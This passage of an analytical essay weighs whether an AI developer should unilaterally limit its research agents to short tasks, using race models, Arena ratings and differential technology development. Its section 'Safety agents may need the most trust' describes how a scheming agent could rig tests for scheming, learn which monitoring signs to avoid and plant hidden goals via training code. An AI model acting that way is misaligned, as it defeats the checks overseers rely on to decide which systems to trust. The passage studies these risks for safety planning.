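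The loop might stay weak because experiments need computing power, ideas may become harder to find, and agents may remain poor at some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, and consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate in easily tested skills while broader abilities lag. In that case, the unrestricted competitor would pull ahead mainly in work that can be scored quickly, and conceptual safety research would gain little from the better agents.

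Others expect a much faster change. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics that AI systems suddenly became so good at. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 a little below 50%, and thinks the report should not have surprised anyone who had been listening to the companies.

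### How long are the leads?

If the cautious developer is clearly ahead, slowing down delays the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) suggests that few developers are in that position. It uses ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Alibaba followed with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424.

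On the usual chess rating scale, a lead of 22 points means people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. They would prefer it to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. The best closed model led the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

These ratings are from March, and they measure which answers people like. Two models with similar ratings could differ greatly in how well they do research. A developer may also use a model internally before releasing it, so a public ranking may not show the lead that matters most for automating research.

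A lead on the capabilities index can be roughly converted into time. Anthropic gained 16 points between February 2025 and, at the latest, September 2026, which is at most about 1.2 months per point. At that rate, a three-point lead would amount to at most about three and a half months.

A mild restriction uses up such a lead slowly. If a developer's capabilities progress falls to 0.9 of its unrestricted rate, a three-month lead over a competitor moving at that full rate lasts 30 months. In the earlier example, where progress fell to 0.4, the same lead lasted five months. A leader could therefore restrict its agents with less risk to its lead in 2026 than after agents have taken over most of the research, when the argument for restricting them is likely to be strongest.

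The size of a developer's lead does not determine whether it will use that lead for safety. Suppose two developers would both reach a dangerous capability in 24 months. If one slips to 30 months, the other has a six-month lead and can use it for safety by waiting until month 30. If one instead speeds up and could get there in 18 months, it also has a six-month lead, but using all of it for safety only returns the date to month 24. Its faster progress may also show competitors what works, and they may speed up too.

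The leader must also recognise the danger and be willing to use its lead to address it. Extra months are probably most useful shortly before the dangerous capability arrives, because researchers can then study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. A three-month lead today is of limited use if a competitor closes it before that point.

### Who does the safety research?

Competition reverses the within-laboratory answer most easily when the restricted developers do a large share of the world's safety research but contribute little to the frontier. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to slow frontier development worldwide, but it does not fit this description well because it had the top Arena rating in March 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself thinks a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads.

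According to Raj, Anthropic disclosed that safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computation as frontier training. It isn't entirely clear what the figure covers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as spending on safety monitoring, which would include the routine supervision of agents.

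If the AI-driven part is a subset of the whole, these percentages imply that safety work relies more heavily on agents than capabilities work does. Suppose 20 of every 100 units of computing power are AI-driven. Safety work receives 6 units, of which 2.4 (40%) are AI-driven. Capabilities work receives the other 94, of which 17.6 (about 19%) are AI-driven. The first share is about 2.1 times the second, whatever figure replaces the 20. Large training runs probably explain much of the difference, but a limit on agents would not slow those runs, so the difference is another reason to expect the limit to affect safety work more.

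One company's percentage cannot show its share of all safety research. That would require comparable figures from other developers, universities and government institutes, preferably counts of researchers as well as computing power. The share also depends heavily on what others do. If four equally large developers devote 6%, 2%, 2% and 2% of their resources to safety, the first does half of the group's safety research. If all four devote 6%, it does a quarter. If outside researchers do a fifth of all safety research, the first developer's share falls to 40% in the first case and 20% in the second.

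### Is any competitor really unrestricted?

The leading developers restrict their agents, but mostly by means other than limiting the length of tasks. Raj reports that every action agents take on Anthropic's most-used internal platform passes through an automatic monitor before it happens. The monitor blocked about one action in 47,000 in August 2026. Each check usually takes only seconds, which suggests that frequent automatic checks can add little delay even with around 30,000 agents running at once. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 after a security incident.

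An agent can still work on long tasks when its developer monitors every action and hardens its training environment. OpenAI's researchers are delegating longer tasks over time, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Unrestricted" is therefore a fair approximation of where OpenAI is heading on task length, although its agents still need frequent help.

A competitor's existing safeguards give everyone more time, but they don't reduce the cross-developer loss, because the competitor would have them whether or not the cautious developer limited its own agents. The restriction still cuts safety research from 1 to s and leaves the competitor's pace unchanged. The loss becomes smaller only if the competitor responds by adding restrictions of its own.

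### Which unknown matters most?

As derived in the previous section, a restriction improves the overall ratio of safety to capabilities progress only if it removes a smaller fraction of the world's safety research than of frontier progress. The evidence supports rough starting values for 2026. If the speed-up is 1.67 and half of it survives the restriction, s is 0.8. Computing power protects capabilities progress from some of the slowdown, so c is about 0.9. The cautious developer's share of safety research (σ) is 0.4 in the four-company example, and its share of frontier progress (w) is 0.25 if four leaders contribute equally.

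With these values the ratio falls to 0.94 of what it would have been, a loss of 6%. The table shows the result of changing one quantity at a time while keeping the others at their starting values.

| Quantity | Starting value | Range | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research retained (s) | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.86 to 1.03 |
| Share of safety research (σ) | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1.01 to 0.86 |
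| Share of frontier progress (w) | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 0.92 to 1.02 |
| Capabilities progress retained (c) | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.97 to 0.92 |

The retained fraction of safety research affects the answer most, closely followed by the developer's share of safety research. A developer could measure the retained fraction by running some safety projects with the limit and similar ones without it. Measuring the developer's share requires figures from several organisations, but collecting them mostly involves counting. Better estimates of how much the limit slows capabilities would change the answer least, even though that slowdown is central to the within-laboratory comparison.

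Changing several values together widens the range. The factor is 0.68 if s is 0.6 and the developer does 80% of safety research but has no influence on the frontier. It is 1.25 if safety research loses nothing, the developer alone controls the frontier and c is 0.8. In the pure cross-developer comparison, the factor equals s, whose starting value is 0.8.

The loss would grow with more automation. Suppose agents eventually make both safety and capabilities research ten times as fast, but the restricted developer keeps only a quarter of the gain. Its safety research would then run at 0.33 of its unrestricted speed (s). If algorithms and computing power contributed equally to progress before the speed-up, its frontier progress would run at about 0.39 of its unrestricted speed (c), because algorithms now account for most of the progress. With the same shares of safety research and frontier progress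 as before, the overall loss would rise from 6% to about 14%, or to about 46% if the developer does 80% of the world's safety research.

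## Does differential technology development favour the restriction or count against it?

Differential technology development is the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A developer might use it to justify a short-horizon restriction, because the rule may slow its capabilities research more than its safety research. But the principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive in the world, and that order can stay the same or get worse even if one laboratory shifts its own balance towards safety.

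### Where the principle comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

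Bostrom added in passing that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are. This matters for the restriction because all the leading developers acting together could change when a dangerous capability arrives, while one developer acting alone may only change who reaches it first. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in the forum essay *Differential technological development*, that it also matters who develops a technology and in what context.

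Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, funders and companies. Their main example is climate policy, where people advanced low-emission technologies to limit the harm from existing ones. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technology:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe.
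- Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology to make it less harmful.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying the technology that causes it.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

Differential technology development was first proposed as a principle of responsible innovation. The version revised in December 2023 describes it as "one lens" for finding options that people should then weigh more broadly. Even if applying it gave a clear result, that would therefore not settle whether a developer should adopt the restriction.

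Much safety research produces understanding, which is not obviously a technology. Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in a broad definition of technology that includes methods and the design of institutions. Tomasik goes further in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* and suggests advancing philosophical sophistication. On these broader views, conceptual alignment research is one of the things to speed up.

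In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a defensive variant of differential technology development in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls it decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't require anyone to trust a central authority. He rejects a general slowdown, partly because it postpones large benefits and partly because "not advancing is unstable", since whoever finds a deniable way to keep going will get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in places, as with nuclear non-proliferation so far, but doesn't think it can work forever.

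Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling. It was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may not be time to build good defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology. He would start with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so no developer could use the pause to overtake another. A developer that restricts only itself does not have this protection against being overtaken by its competitors.

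### The order in one laboratory and in the world

An invented example shows how the two orders can differ. Two developers are each 24 months from building an agent that could seize power. Only the cautious one is working on a test that would reliably detect scheming, and the test needs 20 months of research at normal speed. The restriction cuts its safety research to 0.6 of normal speed and its capabilities research to 0.4, as in the earlier illustrations.

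| Situation | Test ready | Dangerous agent arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 20 | Month 24 | Test is 4 months early |
| Restriction, counting only the cautious developer | Month 33 | Month 60 | Test is 27 months early |
| Restriction, counting both developers | Month 33 | Month 24 | Test is 9 months late |

In the cautious developer's own records, the expected margin would rise from four months to more than two years. But for the world as a whole, the developer has turned a small margin into a shortfall. Even with the milder figure of 0.8 estimated for safety research in 2026, the test would be ready in month 25, a month too late.

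If safety research runs at 0.6 of normal speed, the restriction reverses the order only for methods that need between 14.4 and 24 months of work at normal speed. A method that needs ten months arrives in month 17, well before the dangerous agent. One that needs 30 months would have been late anyway, though the delay grows from six months to 26. A developer that could identify the methods in the 14.4 to 24 month range would have the most reason to exempt them, but it would need a fairly good idea of when the dangerous capability will arrive.

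A method that arrives late can still be useful. Sandbrink and colleagues think differential technology development can help even after some harmful technologies have spread widely, as later safety features did for cars. This helps little if the first dangerous agent causes irreversible harm, but it is more relevant if early schemers are too weak to do lasting damage and the developer can still retrain them.

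### Will a competitor use the result?

Because the principle concerns the whole world, a safety method counts in full only if it reaches the systems that need it. Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, gives a cautionary example in the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that require a code. The military resented the locks, was slow to install them, and may have set the codes to a string of zeros. A competitor could treat a published method for detecting schemers in much the same way, especially if the method slowed its agents or gave frequent false alarms.

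Defensive technologies can reduce the danger from a competitor's AI even if the competitor does not care about safety. If the cautious developer finds and repairs weaknesses in widely used software, it will be harder for a competitor's rogue agent to break into other computers. Better protection for laboratories that make DNA would also help regardless of what competitors do. Delaying this work therefore does more harm than delaying an alignment method that only the cautious developer would have used. The restriction may not slow this work much, though, since a program can often check quickly whether a repair works.

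Short-horizon agents could themselves be a substitute technology, which is the best argument that the restriction serves the principle. A developer that can't use long-horizon agents has to learn how people can complete long projects with short-horizon ones. If it succeeds without losing much speed, other developers may copy it for ordinary commercial reasons. Buterin similarly hopes that developers will build AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents.

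Solar power is an example of a substitute that spread this way. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, total shipments had to grow almost ninefold to halve the price. Early buyers, who bought modules while they were expensive, therefore helped make them cheap for people who cared only about cost. A restricted developer would be like an early buyer, using an inferior method in the hope of improving it.

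However, solar power improved because sales grew across the world. One developer would have to improve short-horizon methods largely on its own, perhaps within a few years, while its competitors improved long-horizon ones. The restriction also doesn't guarantee any such research, since a developer that just stops its agents every two hours and accepts the delay produces nothing for others to adopt. To claim this benefit, the developer should study how to divide long projects and publish what it learns, including how much speed it loses.

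Nielsen argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that making one AI system completely safe doesn't make an enemy's systems safe, and that small teams can often match a frontier system a few years later. If today's leading developers adopted short-horizon limits, they would therefore delay the danger, but the limits would have to keep spreading as more people became able to build dangerous agents.

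### When the cautious developer is ahead

The restriction fits the principle better if the cautious developer leads the frontier, because slowing its capabilities research then delays the dangerous technology, at least until a competitor catches up. Nielsen's example of a durable lead is ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. People in the industry told him that its advantage would be very hard to copy, and he thinks doing so might take well over a decade. The United States has used that monopoly to restrict sales to China. Nothing in the 2026 figures suggests that an AI developer has a comparable lead, so a leader can probably change the order in which technologies arrive only if they would have arrived close together anyway.

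Bostrom's 2002 essay also contains an argument against slowing a responsible leader. He classed developments as neutral for security if they helped attack and defence equally, but thought them advantageous when a responsible country made them, because they increased its superiority over possible enemies. A cautious developer could say the same about capabilities research that is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, since restricting it would give up an advantage to a less careful competitor.

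The analogy with weapons is weaker than it looks, because superior weapons can protect a responsible country from an enemy, but a more capable AI system doesn't protect its developer from the system's own hidden goals. A lead helps safety mainly because it lets the leader slow down later or use its systems to build defences. If the leader intends to do neither, its good intentions are not a reason to count its capabilities research as protective.

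### If competitors would do the work anyway

Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because someone else will do it. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that they almost never use this argument against increases in funding, for example by saying that a government should cut its research budget because foreign researchers will do the work anyway. He suggests self-interest as one explanation.

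A developer that expects competitors to replace the capabilities research it gives up should also consider that they might replace some of its safety research. Whether they do depends on who wants the results. Many companies will pay for more capable agents, and customers also want agents that follow instructions and don't invent facts. Far fewer would pay for a theory of when training produces schemers. Differential technology development therefore counts most strongly against the restriction where the restriction delays safety research that no one else has a reason to fund.

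Sandberg gives a further reason why one developer can add protection more easily than it can prevent danger. Developers judge risks imperfectly, so the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will build something harmful by mistake. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly building a harmful system, the chance that at least one builds it is about 67%. If one of the five commits never to build it, the chance falls only to about 59%.

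Having several developers helps with a protective technology, because only one of them has to see its value and build it. A developer that restricts all its agents while its competitors do not therefore gives up some of the work in which a single developer can make the most difference. In return, it reduces the danger only slightly, unless it is ahead of the others. This is a strong reason to treat safety and capabilities research differently, provided that the developer can tell them apart.

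### Which research is protective?

People have often misjudged what a technology would do. Sandberg recalls that Soviet censors saw no military value in a physicist's work on surfaces that reflect little radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to develop stealth aircraft. Bostrom's 2002 essay listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as protective.

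Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology and when progress is gradual. Long-horizon agents meet both conditions fairly well. The feared danger comes from their pursuit of goals over long periods, and researchers can measure how the length of tasks they complete grows from one model to the next. By contrast, "safety research" describes a purpose, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a project qualifies.

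A limit on all agents therefore has a practical advantage over one that exempts safety projects. An inspector can check how long an agent ran without knowing why, but an exemption requires someone to decide what counts as a safety project. Nielsen recommends that independent people from varied backgrounds regularly review whether a line of work is really protective. A developer that grants exemptions could ask outsiders to do this.

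Some safety results also advance capabilities. A better monitoring program, for example, might let every developer run agents for longer with fewer human checks. Slowing safety research would therefore also slow frontier capabilities slightly, and one might hope that this makes up for the lost safety research.

Differential technology development probably doesn't favour the restriction. Suppose that safety research at normal speed adds 20% to the pace of the frontier, and that a dangerous capability is 24 months away without the restriction. If the restriction cuts safety research to 0.6 of normal speed, the frontier slows and the capability arrives after 25.7 months. By then the developer has completed 15.4 months' worth of safety research, compared with 24 if there were no restriction and 14.4 if the restriction didn't slow the frontier. The delay therefore recovers only about a tenth of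 the lost safety research.

The balance could be different for a particular result that helps capabilities a great deal and safety only a little. The developer can keep such a result private or delay its publication, which has a much smaller downside than slowing all its safety research.

### Three policies

A cautious developer could restrict all its research agents, restrict only those doing capabilities research, or restrict none and give safety research more computing power.

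| Policy | Safety research | Dangerous capabilities in the world | Assumption about scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict all research agents | Slower | Later if the developer influences the frontier | Any long-horizon agent may be dangerous, whatever its job |
| Restrict capabilities agents only | Unchanged at first | Later if the developer influences the frontier | The danger lies mainly in capabilities work, and people can trust or control the safety agents |
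| Restrict none and fund safety | Faster if computing power is scarce | Almost unchanged | Other safeguards can contain the developer's agents, or scheming is unlikely |

Restricting only the agents that do capabilities research follows the principle of differential technology development most literally, because it slows dangerous work without directly slowing protective work. But if the developer has no influence on the frontier, this policy achieves nothing and may later leave its safety researchers with weaker agents.

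The developer can give safety work more computing power without having a lead, and its other research may lose little as a result. As reported above, safety work (possibly including routine monitoring) received about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in one sample week. Raising that share to 12% would cut the computing power for the rest by only about 6%. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, safety research would become 41% faster and the rest would slow by about 3%.

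The square root is only an assumption. But Sandberg notes that early work in a new field often yields the largest gains, which is a reason to expect extra resources to achieve a lot in neglected parts of safety research. He also expects less resistance to new funding than to limits on existing work. The benefit would be much smaller if safety research mainly lacked experienced people.

The developer can also combine extra computing power with a restriction. If the restriction slows safety research to 0.8 of its normal speed, then on the same assumption the developer could restore that speed by raising safety research's share of computing power from 6% to about 9.4%. If the restriction slows it to 0.6, the share would have to rise to about 16.7%. This works only where more experiments can make up for the time lost to the restriction. It wouldn't help if finished work were waiting for someone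 to review it.

### Safety agents may need the most trust

A schemer's safety research could be worse than useless, because developers rely on such work to decide which systems to trust.

Sabotage of capabilities research often shows up in the results. If an agent deliberately designs a poor training method, the resulting model scores badly and the researchers try something else. But if an agent weakens a test for scheming, the next model passes, which is what the researchers hoped to see. The agent may also learn how the developer's monitoring works and which warning signs to avoid showing.

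Suppose there is a 25% chance that a new model is a schemer, and that a test that has not been rigged detects 80% of schemers and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is a schemer falls to about 6%. Now suppose the agents that wrote the test come from the same family of models, are schemers whenever the new model is one, and in that case rig the test so that the new model always passes. The chance after a pass is still 25%, but the developer believes it is about 6%, so it may give the model more freedom.

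Agents doing capabilities research could also do this kind of harm, because they may write the code that trains the next model and could use it to pass on a hidden goal. Limiting only capabilities agents guards against this but leaves the tests exposed to safety agents. Without any restriction, only the developer's other safeguards protect the training code and the tests.

A rough calculation shows how likely scheming must be for the restriction to yield more sound safety research. Let p be the chance that unrestricted safety agents are schemers, and suppose that schemers' research is worthless and that the restriction removes the risk of scheming entirely. Unrestricted agents then produce 1 − p units of sound research on average, and restricted ones produce s, the retained fraction. If s is 0.8, the restriction yields more sound research when p is above 20%. If a schemer's research did as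 much harm as honest research does good, the unrestricted average would be 1 − 2p, and the threshold would fall to 10%.

Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 25% is above both thresholds, although he made it for somewhat better than human-level systems with long-horizon training. Someone who shares Shah's doubts about long-term goals would choose a much lower figure, and on that view the restriction's main effect is to reduce safety research. The calculation also favours the restriction by assuming that it removes the whole risk, which it may not. If it only halved the risk, p would have to be about 33% before restricted agents produced more sound research, assuming a schemer's work is worthless rather than harmful.

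The developer could set different limits for safety agents depending on their task. It could let agents run for longer on work that people or independently written programs can check, such as reducing a known fault or repairing insecure software. It could keep tighter limits on agents that design tests for scheming, maintain the monitoring or assemble the case that a new model is safe, and have people or an unrelated model repeat the most important results. For a developer without a clear lead, this fits differential technology development better than one limit for all research agents, because it slows safety research mainly where a hidden schemer could do the most damage.

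## When does a unilateral restriction lower the overall risk?

A restriction can worsen the ratio of safety to capabilities progress and still make a catastrophe less likely, because it also makes the cautious developer's own systems less dangerous. The ratio omits that benefit, so the developer has to compare the risk it removes from its own systems with the risk it adds elsewhere.

### Risk from acting and risk from holding back

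Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that faces this choice. The developer shares the values and beliefs of people who worry about AI risk, but its circumstances force it to build and deploy powerful systems anyway. For example, it may have a competitor a year behind and think that letting it catch up would be disastrous.

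Action risk is the chance that the developer's own misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk is the chance that someone else causes one. A safety measure that slows the developer down lowers its action risk but may raise its inaction risk.

Suppose that a restriction cuts the developer's own risk from 10% to 4%, and that the risk from others is 15% without it. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both without the restriction is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. With the restriction, the developer's own systems are safe 96% of the time, so the world does at least as well if

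0.96 × (1 − risk from others) ≥ 0.765

The restriction therefore lowers the overall risk as long as the risk from others rises to no more than about 20%. That threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the developer's systems were before the restriction.

| Own risk without the restriction | Own risk with it | Highest acceptable risk from others (15% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 29% |
| 10% | 4% | 20% |
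| 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 3% | 1% | 17% |

The risks may not be independent, because they partly depend on the same unknown facts. Suppose there is a 25% chance that ordinary training produces schemers. If it does, the developer's systems cause a catastrophe 40% of the time and other developers' systems do so 60% of the time. If it doesn't, nobody's systems cause one. The overall figures are still 10% and 15%, but the restriction now lowers the overall risk only if the risk from others stays below about 18%. Making one developer's systems safe reduces the overall risk less when its competitors' systems are likely to fail in the same circumstances.

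Losing safety research is one way the restriction could raise the risk from other developers. Gan's illustrative figure is that a year of safety research cuts the hazard from later systems to about 0.36 of its previous level. At that rate, a rise in the risk from others from 15% to 20% corresponds to losing about four months of research. With the starting values for 2026, the cautious developer does 40% of the world's safety research and keeps 80% of its speed, so the world loses about two months of research over two years, and the restriction lowers the overall risk. If the developer does 80% of the research and keeps only 60% of its speed, the world loses nearly eight months, and the restriction raises the overall risk. This assumes that competitors use all the research they can get and don't become more reckless for other reasons.

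### Cost as lost speed

Redwood Research also suggests estimating how much a safety measure reduces the developer's effective serial speed. This is its rate of progress towards its goals, relative to the rate it would achieve if it ignored action risk completely. For example, a measure might slow progress by the same amount as making all the developer's computing power and labour 20% slower. This lets the developer compare a limit on task length with very different measures, such as monitoring every action.

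The developer still needs a model of how delay changes the danger, because lost speed is not itself a risk. Under the earlier formula, a developer with a one-year lead over an otherwise equally fast competitor could slow down by 20% and stay ahead for five years, while one with no lead would fall behind immediately.

A single figure for speed also doesn't show which research has slowed. Two restrictions could each slow research by 20% overall, even if one barely affects safety research and the other halves its speed. The trade-off model can therefore account for a limit that slows safety research only if the developer measures safety progress separately.

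Giving up capabilities can lead a reasonable developer to give up less progress for safety later. If extra progress is worth less to a developer as it becomes more powerful, a more powerful developer will give up more of that progress for safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread between companies through products, new staff, conversations and hacking.

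Better evidence about scheming also helps the developer decide whether to keep the restriction. If the developer learns that scheming is likely, it can accept more risk from competitors in return for safer systems of its own, and if it learns that scheming is unlikely, it can lift the restriction. Research on how often training produces schemers is therefore especially valuable when the two options seem about equally risky.

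### When unrestricted agents might sabotage safety research

The previous section compared restricted research with research by agents that might be schemers. But a schemer might not sabotage its work, and the developer might notice if it did. The relevant probability is therefore q, the chance that unrestricted agents sabotage the safety research without the developer noticing.

If successful sabotage makes the research worthless and restricted agents never attempt it, the earlier comparison still applies, with q as the risk. Restricted research, which keeps a fraction s of its speed, is worth more on average when

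s > 1 − q

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the agents are schemers, an 80% chance that schemers try sabotage and a 50% chance that the developer misses it. Then q is 10%, and the restriction has to preserve more than 90% of the speed of safety research. Preserving 80% would not be enough, although it would be if every schemer successfully sabotaged its work.

However, comparing average research output understates the harm of losing all the research. On Gan's figure, two years of sound safety research would cut the hazard to 0.13 of its original level. With a 10% chance that sabotage makes all of it worthless, the average hazard is about 0.22 of the original. Restricted agents working at 80% speed would reduce it to about 0.20, which is slightly better. The restriction breaks even when q, the chance of such sabotage, is about 7.5%, far below the 20% break-even point for average research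 output.

The calculation assumes that one act of sabotage ruins the whole research programme. This is plausible if copies of one model do all the work and share a hidden goal. It is less plausible if people and unrelated models reproduce the main results, because the developer would then probably lose only part of the work.

### A developer moved by outside pressure

A developer may care much less about catastrophe than the people trying to influence its decisions, which Redwood Research calls "limited political will". The trade-off model still works in simple cases. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company accepts safety measures up to a certain cost. If those employees understand the risks and can choose the measures, they will ask for the ones that reduce risk most for that cost.

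The model fails when the developer responds to people who have different beliefs about what is safe. A company worried about criticism from poorly informed staff will choose whatever calms them most cheaply. A company that depends on outside risk assessors will work on problems that the assessors can explain to their own audience. Legislators have to choose rules in advance, make them easy to check and defend them against lobbying. In each case, a measure can greatly reduce risk at low cost and still have little chance of adoption.

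Outside pressure could lead a developer to adopt the wrong kind of short-horizon restriction. A cap on running time is easier to check and explain than short training episodes, but the argument about scheming supports short training more directly. Such a cap might slow safety research without changing the agents' goals.

A legal limit on the total risk would avoid this problem, since a company could meet it by whatever means worked best. Redwood Research doubts that such a limit would work, because it expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover a year, which regulators would consider insane if they believed the estimate. A company that passed a legal test would therefore probably have done so with an inaccurate risk assessment.

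People who want safer AI have to judge each proposal by its cost and by how likely a company is to adopt it properly. They may prefer measures that outsiders can test, because these still offer some protection when the company isn't sincerely trying to make them work.

### How competitors respond to one developer's caution

The risk from competitors also depends on whether they slow down or speed up when one developer holds back. Several models of competition cover this, but in most of them developers can choose to be safe without first having to discover how through research.

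*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's precaution level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes another team's success. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

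If n teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if this is negative. With µ and e both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, it falls to zero. More information can make matters worse. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 67% if everyone knows everyone's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

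Under the same rules, one team's restraint can lower the overall risk even if its rival doesn't fully match it. Suppose one of two teams openly commits to full precautions, with µ and e at 1 and no information about capabilities. Its rival then faces an easier race, and its best response is to raise its own precautions from 0.5 to about 0.82. The rival wins two thirds of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The committed team also gains, because its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%. If the rival doesn't know about the commitment and keeps its precautions at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls only to 44%.

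Most of the benefit therefore comes from the rival's response. But the model doesn't cover a limit that slows safety research, because it assumes teams can adopt any level of precautions without first working out how. If delays in safety methods made both teams' precautions 20% less effective, the chance of disaster after the open commitment would be about 30%. The precautions would have to become 43% less effective to bring it back to 50%.

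Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that one firm's commitment can help. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more dangerous. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm even if it had left the race, so it may as well try to win. If one firm can convincingly commit to greater safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too.

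A short-horizon restriction differs from that commitment because it makes a developer's resources less productive for both speed and safety, whereas the committed firm moves resources from speed to safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Making research less productive could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms. Their finding concerns a change for all firms, so it doesn't directly predict what happens when one developer restricts itself.

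Of these models, the one in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to representing a limit on all research agents. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If one developer has to pay more for computing power, it can afford less of both. The model measures safety by the odds of avoiding a disaster, so odds of nine to one mean a 10% chance of disaster. More spending on safety improves the odds, but better performance may worsen them, because more capable systems can be harder to make safe.

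Cutting safety and performance research equally can raise or lower the developer's own risk of disaster. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power they receive, and that a restriction has the same effect as cutting the computing power for each to 60% of its former level. Starting from 10%, the risk rises to 12.5% if better performance doesn't make safety harder. It stays at 10% if a 1% increase in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 1%, and falls to about 8% if the same increase lowers those odds by 2%.

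Jensen and colleagues also ask whether an outsider should subsidise the more cautious of two developers. Their general claims rest on calculations of how each developer would respond at many different settings, not on proofs. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the more cautious developer when its competitor thinks safety is far easier to achieve than it does. If the difference is moderate, subsidising the less cautious developer can be safer, because a less cautious developer that falls behind sacrifices more safety to catch up than a cautious one would.

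A unilateral restriction acts like a subsidy in reverse. It can lower the overall risk if it relieves pressure on a competitor that would then spend more on safety. A competitor that thinks safety is trivial would see little reason to spend more, so the restriction is unlikely to lower the risk in that case. The model omits part of the harm from slower safety research. It assumes that each developer produces its own safety and learns nothing from the other's results, so the cautious developer's restriction can't deprive its competitor of a method for detecting schemers.

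People may also respond more to a rival's conduct than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players advanced 1.5 steps for an unsafe choice and one step for a safe one. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option. In one analysis, players had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it if their opponent had just done so, but the researchers looked for this effect only after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt others too.

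### Being ahead, level or behind

The effect of a restriction also depends on how it changes the developers' positions in the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a risky technology over several rounds. In each round, a state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most capable version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. Once a state fully masters the technology, it can deploy without danger.

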